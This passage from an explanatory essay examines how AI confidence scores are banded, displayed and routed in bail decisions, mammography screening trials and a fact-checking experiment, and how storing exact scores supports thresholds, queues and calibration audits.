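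Kentucky's cutoffs didn't match what judges had been doing. Before the law, judges waived money bail in 32% of cases. Albright calculates that recommending waivers for scores below 4 would have matched this rate, but the law set the line at 14. Judges differed from each other and knew other facts about each defendant, so if they had heard the scores, the share of waivers would probably have fallen gradually as scores rose. It did so from 0 to 5, perhaps because judges could easily tell when someone had almost no record. From 6 to 13 it was nearly flat, which suggests that judges who heard "moderate" couldn't tell a 6 from a 13.

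This flat stretch and the jump of 9.9 percentage points at its lower edge are the best evidence that showing bands instead of exact scores changed decisions. A defendant with 6 points was treated like one with 13, although 6 points is much closer to "low".

The recommendation affected far more people, though. Waivers of money bail rose by between 10 and 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13, which covered 90% of defendants. Among people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no points, judges had waived it in 66% of cases, and the law raised this by about 15 percentage points. The judges already knew these defendants were low-risk, so the label gave them no new information, and a more precise score could not have caused the rise.

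Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets judges share the blame for mistakes. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. A judge who followed a recommendation shares the blame with the legislature. In the clerk's terms, this lowers L, the cost of wrongly accepting a claim, and so lowers the threshold 1 − C/L. If a company rule cut the clerk's own share of that cost from $100 to $50 while a check still cost $10, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.8. The clerk would then accept claims scored 0.85, which previously needed a check.

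Other records fit this account. Albright cites David Hausman's finding that US immigration officers released half as many detainees after their software stopped recommending release, though its risk predictions changed at the same time. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that release rates in a bail system fell sharply where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Judges there often overruled the algorithm, and 90% of them made worse decisions than the algorithm when they did. Giving judges finer scores and more freedom would therefore remove the sharp drop at the cutoff but might not improve their decisions.

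A finer scale doesn't remove an abrupt difference in treatment created by policy. In Allegheny County, screeners saw 20 levels, but families with removal scores of 17 and 18 still faced different procedures. On balance, the policy tied to the label explains most of the change in how many people were treated leniently in Kentucky. The label itself explains a jump for people near the cutoffs, and at the lower cutoff that jump was at least as large as the recommendation's separate effect at the upper one.

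### What no agency has tried

These records can't show how many bands an official needs, because none of the agencies changed only the number of bands. Kentucky's judges heard three labels both before and after the law. Oregon's child-protection screeners see scores from 1 to 4, according to the Oregon Department of Human Services, while Allegheny uses 20 levels, but the agencies also differ in models, laws and staff, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of the scale. *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands* compiled more than ten thousand court records from before and after Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS, but comparing those records measures the effect of the whole tool.

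Researchers also seldom know which decisions were right, because they can see whether a released defendant missed a court date but not whether a jailed one would have. Albright's study therefore measures how labels changed judges' decisions, and does not show whether exact scores would have led them to jail fewer people who posed no danger.

### From checklists to newer AI systems

Kentucky's tool added up points and Allegheny's was a statistical model of administrative records, but both predicted events that nobody could check at the time. A bail judge, for example, could not look up what the defendant was going to do. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish such predictions from diagnoses, where a right answer already exists and a person could in principle find it. Much of the work people now give to language models is diagnosis in this sense. The insurance clerk can open the file, so a confidence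 label that is too low may lead to ten minutes of unnecessary checking, while one that is too high can still let a wrong payment through.

The effect of blame doesn't depend on how the software works, so it probably carries over to language models. If an insurer tells its clerks that they may pay any claim marked "high confidence", a clerk who follows the rule has an excuse when the claim turns out to be wrong. Clerks would probably check fewer such claims, whether the mark came from a checklist or a language model. The size of the effect in Kentucky is a poor guide to its size in an insurance office, where a wrong decision is unlikely to end a career.

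Band cutoffs may create larger cliffs with language models, because their stated confidence clusters on a few values, as Dai and Wang found. Moving the start of the "high" band from 95 to 96 would remove the label from every answer that GPT-5.2 scored at 95, its most common score. A new version of the model that favoured 90 could also move a large share of answers into a different band, even if they were right just as often.

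An organisation that shows its staff bands can look for these cliffs in its own records if it stores the exact scores. If a classifier gives finely spread scores and staff see only "medium" and "high", the organisation can compare how staff treat outputs just below and just above the cut. If it also shows randomly chosen staff a different number of bands, it should give everyone the same instructions. For language models whose scores are nearly all 90, 95 or 100, only the comparison between randomly chosen groups would work, because too few outputs fall close to either side of a cut.

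## Systems in which a rule reads the score

Software often acts on a score before anyone looks at the case. The insurer's software might pay every claim scored at least 0.9, sort the rest into a queue, or multiply each claim's chance of being wrong by the money at stake. People still check cases, but a rule determines which ones they see. Software compares 0.8734 with a threshold as easily as it compares "high" with "medium", so the clerk's reasons for preferring a short number don't apply.

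### A queue inside one band

Suppose a top-risk band holds 1,000 outputs whose chances of being wrong are spread evenly from 5% to 15%, and reviewers have time to check 200. If the software has only the band to go on, it has to pick 200 at random, and the reviewers find 20 of the 100 errors on average. If it ranks the outputs by exact score, it picks those with error rates between 13% and 15%, and the reviewers find 28 on average. The reviewers need only the ranked list and don't have to see the scores. If each missed error costs $100, ranking saves $800 for the same work.

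Finer bands recover most of this gain. Splitting the band in half finds 25 errors, and splitting it into fifths finds all 28, because the top fifth holds the 200 outputs that the reviewers can check. If a reviewer is away and the others can check only 150, the software must pick at random within the top fifth, but on average this finds less than half an error fewer than exact scores would. Exact scores remove the need to guess the reviewers' capacity in advance.

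Ranking helps less if the scores put outputs in the wrong order. If real error rates rise only half as fast as the scores suggest, 12% of the top 200 outputs are wrong, and checking them finds 24 errors. An operator can test the order by having reviewers check outputs from both ends of the band. If the scores are accurate, 14% of the top fifth and 6% of the bottom fifth should be wrong. Checking about 220 outputs from each fifth gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. Tied scores are another problem with language models. In Dai and Wang's test, 42% of GPT-5.2's answers were scored at 95, so a queue would leave those answers in arbitrary order.

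When stakes differ, the software should sort by expected loss instead of by score. Suppose the insurer loses the full amount of any claim it wrongly pays. A $250 claim with a 14% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $35, and a $500 claim with a 6% chance has an expected loss of $30, so the smaller claim should come first. If the software has only a 5–15% band for both claims and assumes 10%, it calculates $25 and $50 and puts them in the wrong order. Sorting by expected loss also requires well-calibrated scores, because the software multiplies them by sums of money.

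### One radiologist or two

The best-tested rule of this kind comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether one radiologist was enough when an AI system gave the images a low risk score. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading.

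For each woman in the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara calculated a risk score on a continuous scale from 1 to 10. It also converted the score to a whole number, with the conversion set so that each number would cover about a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read the examinations numbered 1 to 9, and two read those numbered 10.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that screening found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the other group. Almost the same number of healthy women were called back for tests, 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, mainly because two radiologists read only 7% of its examinations.

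Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a woman's images were read as clear. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out a 20% increase, the largest the researchers had set as acceptable, but doesn't establish a reduction. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy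 women in both groups.

Reading images once instead of twice can't by itself find more cancers. The extra detections probably came from other parts of the procedure, such as the marks the program drew on suspicious areas. The trial tested all the parts together, so it can't show how much the triage rule or the score display contributed.

### What the radiologists saw

The radiologists saw the number from 1 to 10 in their list of examinations and on the image screen. They did not see the decimals, but the software used them to flag every examination with a continuous score above 9.8 as "10H". The researchers set this threshold using scores from their own screening population so that it would flag the riskiest 1%. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows how much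 risk varied with the score.

| Score shown | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,385 | Two | 72 | 33 |
| 10H | 490 | Two | 136 | About 4 |

Without the flag, the last two rows would have looked the same on the screen, although radiologists found cancer about nine times as often in the last row. Part of that difference may come from the flag itself, because the researchers told radiologists to call back women marked 10H unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Even so, the radiologists called back only 39% of those women, and 72% of the women they called back had cancer. The hospital could not have added the flag if the program had exported only whole numbers.

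The researchers hoped that showing radiologists the scores would lead them to raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely and to look harder when they knew it was likely. Ten levels and a flag were probably precise enough for this. Radiologists read each examination before switching on the program's marks, so their first judgment was partly independent of the program.

### A German programme with almost nothing on the screen

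*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), describes a sparser display. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. The program, Vara MG, calculated scores between 0 and 1 but never showed them to radiologists. It tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal". If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be clear, an alert called the safety net prompted them to look again. The program showed nothing on the remaining examinations. The researchers used past German examinations to set the score thresholds so that about 60% would get the tag and 1.5% would trigger the safety net.

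After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The share of women called back did not differ significantly. The safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. They still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged "normal".

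PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose whether to use the program for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read all the tagged examinations in the AI program, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had better tools for difficult images. The comparison group therefore had more high-risk women. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and give most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the program's maker.

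Eisemann and colleagues also calculated, without trying it on patients, what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged "normal". Reading work would have fallen by 57% and callbacks by 15%, while the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group.

These results apply to particular programs and rules. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, combined MASAI with two other prospective studies and found a 13% increase in detection, but it advises against using that figure because the studies addressed different questions. In one of them, for example, AI replaced one of the two radiologists for every woman.

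### Which cases to automate and what to show for the rest

In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested a rule that routed a language model's outputs by score. They asked GPT-4o whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and used the probabilities it assigned to the words "true" and "false". They calibrated these probabilities by sorting them into 200 bins and replacing each with the share of true statements in its bin. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the exact calibrated probability for every statement.

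When the figure was above 69% or below 33%, people did worse than they would have by copying the AI system's answer, but in between they did better. At 50%, the AI system's answer was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the software should decide the confident cases itself and refer the rest to people, along with the exact figure. They tested this in a second stage, in which 2,000 other people judged statements under five arrangements.

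| Who decides the confident cases | What people see | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People | One of three figures: 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% |
| People | The exact figure | 72.3% |
| Software | The same figure, 57%, for every referred case | 74.7% |
| Software | The exact figure | 74.9% |

GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Letting the software decide the confident cases added 2.6 percentage points when people saw exact figures. Showing exact figures for the cases referred to people, instead of one figure for all of them, added only 0.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all the value of the exact scores therefore came from routing, which also cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20.

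Agarwal and colleagues predicted from their first-stage data that people would do best with exact figures, but only 0.3 points better than with a coarse display of three well-chosen figures. In the second stage, people shown the three figures did 0.2 points better than those shown exact figures, a difference indistinguishable from chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller loss from the coarse display.

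The result also provides little evidence about labels such as "high". The three figures were percentages, each equal to the true average in its band, and the researchers had set the boundaries between bands where they expected these participants to do best. An insurer that divided its scores at round numbers and showed colours would probably be using a worse display.

A routing rule with two cutoffs needs only three confidence levels to run. But Agarwal and colleagues needed exact figures to find the cutoffs, and the best cutoffs changed with the design. For example, when people got no individual figures, the software should have decided every case below 39% instead of 33%. They also estimated that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, software would refer far fewer cases to people, and the best arrangement would be only negligibly better than full automation. This estimate combines the new model's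 scores with the behaviour of people in 2024, and professional fact-checkers might add more than members of an online panel.

People sometimes do better without seeing the score, even on cases that the software refers to them. Amin and colleagues model a person who counts some evidence twice because the AI system's score already reflects it. In their model, seeing the score always helps if this overlap in evidence is small. If the overlap is moderate, a weak system's score makes the person do worse than with no score, while the benefit of a more capable system's score outweighs the double counting. When the score would make the person do worse, the software could still use it for the queue without showing it to them.

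### Moving a threshold

An organisation that stores exact scores can change its rule without changing the model. If the cost of a check rises from $10 to $20 with $100 at stake, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and the insurer changes one number in its software. If the software stored only "below 0.9" and "0.9 or above", the insurer could not tell which of the claims below 0.9 to release.

Changes in the error rate also move the cut. Suppose the software's mistakes rise from 5% of claims to 10% but otherwise look the same as before. The overall odds of an error were 1 to 19 and are now 1 to 9, so every claim's odds of being wrong rise by a factor of 19/9. A claim scored 0.95 had error odds of 1 to 19 and now has odds of 1 to 9, so it is right 90% of the time. The clerk's threshold of 0.9 now corresponds to a stored score of 0.95, and claims scored between 0.9 and 0.95, which the software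 used to pay automatically, now need a check.

Medical researchers use stored decimals in a similar way. *Personalized breast cancer screening with selective addition of digital breast tomosynthesis* examined which women should get a second, three-dimensional type of breast X-ray. The study used Transpara, which rounds its decimal score up to a whole number for display, but the researchers tested different cutoffs on the decimal score. With whole numbers, each change in the cutoff would have moved about a tenth of the women across it.

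### Comparing rules across thresholds

An organisation may not know its exact threshold, or may serve people who disagree about it. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure for this situation, called net benefit, which they developed for medical prediction models. Applied to checking outputs, it is

net benefit = (errors caught)/*n* − (correct outputs checked)/*n* × *q*/(1 − *q*)

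where *n* is the number of outputs and *q* is the chance of error at which checking becomes worthwhile. For the clerk, *q* is C/L, or 10%. The fraction *q*/(1 − *q*) is then 1/9, because a needless check costs $10 and catching an error saves $90 after the cost of the check.

The table applies this to the queue of 1,000 outputs with error rates from 5% to 15%, but with no limit on how many the reviewers can check. Each entry is the net benefit per 1,000 outputs, and checking nothing has a net benefit of 0.

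| Checking is worthwhile above | Exact score | Flag fixed at 10% | Band only, check all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 26.6 | 24.5 | 21.7 |
| 10% | 13.9 | 13.9 | 0 |
| 12% | 5.1 | 2.8 | 0 |

At 10%, the exact score is worth the same as catching 13.9 errors with no needless checks. At $90 per error, that is $1,250, or $1.25 per output, the same amount the clerk lost on each claim shown as 90%. A chart of net benefit against *q*, called a decision curve, shows where a score helps and where checking everything or nothing would do as well. An organisation needs exact scores to draw the whole curve, because stored bands let it evaluate only a few rules.

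### Rare and severe errors

Rounding scores does the most harm to a rule's decisions when errors are rare but very expensive. Suppose a wrong output costs $5,000, a check costs $10, and a month's outputs include 50,000 scored at 99% and 50,000 scored at 99.9%. Accepting an output costs $50 on average in the first group and $5 in the second, so the software should send the first group for checking and accept the second, for a total expected cost of $750,000. If the software rounds both scores to whole percentages, the second group becomes "100%", and a rule that takes this literally still correctly accepts those outputs, but only because it treats them as certain to be right. If the software instead stores both scores as "99–100%", the average expected loss is $27.50 per output, so it sends everything for checking, which costs $1,000,000.

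In MASAI, screening found no cancer in about 99.98% of women with scores of 1 to 7 and about 99.5% of women with scores of 8 or 9. Rounded to the nearest whole percentage, both figures would be 100%. But radiologists found cancer about 24 times as often in the second group, and the program marked suspicious areas only for scores of 8 and above.

Even this trial could not measure such small risks precisely. With six cancers among 30,464 women, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.07 to 0.43 per 1,000.

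### Checking the scores afterwards

Stored scores also let an operator check calibration once the outcomes are known, and move the cuts if the scores were wrong. Exact scores let the operator group the outputs for this check in whatever way turns out to be useful. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, which tested Transpara on biopsy cases and published lesion scores, had no exact figure for any lesion scored 42 or below and counted all of these as zero. It therefore could not have shown whether a lesion scored 40 was riskier than one scored 5.

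If a rule sends reviewers only the riskiest outputs, the operator can't learn from their reviews how often the others are wrong. In PRAIM, radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" and found 20 cancers among them. If software had cleared those examinations automatically, the cancers would have been found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening.

A random sample solves much of this problem. Suppose the insurer's software automatically pays 50,000 claims a month and its scores imply that 0.5% are wrong. Checking 500 of them at random costs $5,000 and should turn up two or three errors. If it turns up ten, the real error rate is probably closer to 2%, and the threshold is too low or the scores have drifted. Updates make these checks more important, because a new version can score the same case differently. Vara's maker updated its AI models three times during PRAIM. The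 MASAI researchers plan to store the trial's images so they can run updated programs on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes.

### Exact scores inside and coarse scores on the screen

An operator can combine these uses by storing the exact score, running the rules on it, and showing overseers a band, a flag or nothing. The system can then still sort the queue by score, the operator can still change the threshold, and reviewers don't have to read digits they can't use. If outside customers see only the screen, this also gives anyone trying to steal the model less information.

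The weakness of these systems is that overseers can't question a cutoff they can't see. Transpara gives each suspicious area a score of up to 100 and converts the highest of these into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* reports, citing a personal communication, that the conversion uses a proprietary look-up table. A radiologist who sees a 9 can't tell from the screen how close the examination came to a 10, which would have sent it to a second reader.

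Some of the program's cutoffs are public. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool for mammography* reports that the vendor's guide to Transpara gives the limits of its three risk categories and the number of cancers to expect in each (0.25, 4 and 167 per 1,000 examinations). A hospital can compare those figures with its own results and complain if they differ. Other designers could likewise print beside a flag where the cutoff lies and how often outputs on each side of it have been wrong. They could also let an overseer open the exact score for a particular case, which would take no attention when nobody wants it.

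Publishing the cutoff doesn't help with cases that software handles alone. A radiologist in MASAI read every examination, so a badly placed cutoff could deprive a woman of a second reader but not of the first. The insurance clerk never sees a claim that the software has already paid. A rule that pays every claim scored above 0.9 would pay the one scored 0.99 that the clerk checked earlier because of a mismatched signature. Leaving people out of these decisions hardly mattered in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, where a formula that combined people's own judgments with the AI system's figures was right 75.3% of the time, against 74.9% for the best routing rule. An insurer whose clerks notice more than the software does would lose more, and could measure the loss by comparing the clerks' findings in the random sample with those claims' scores.
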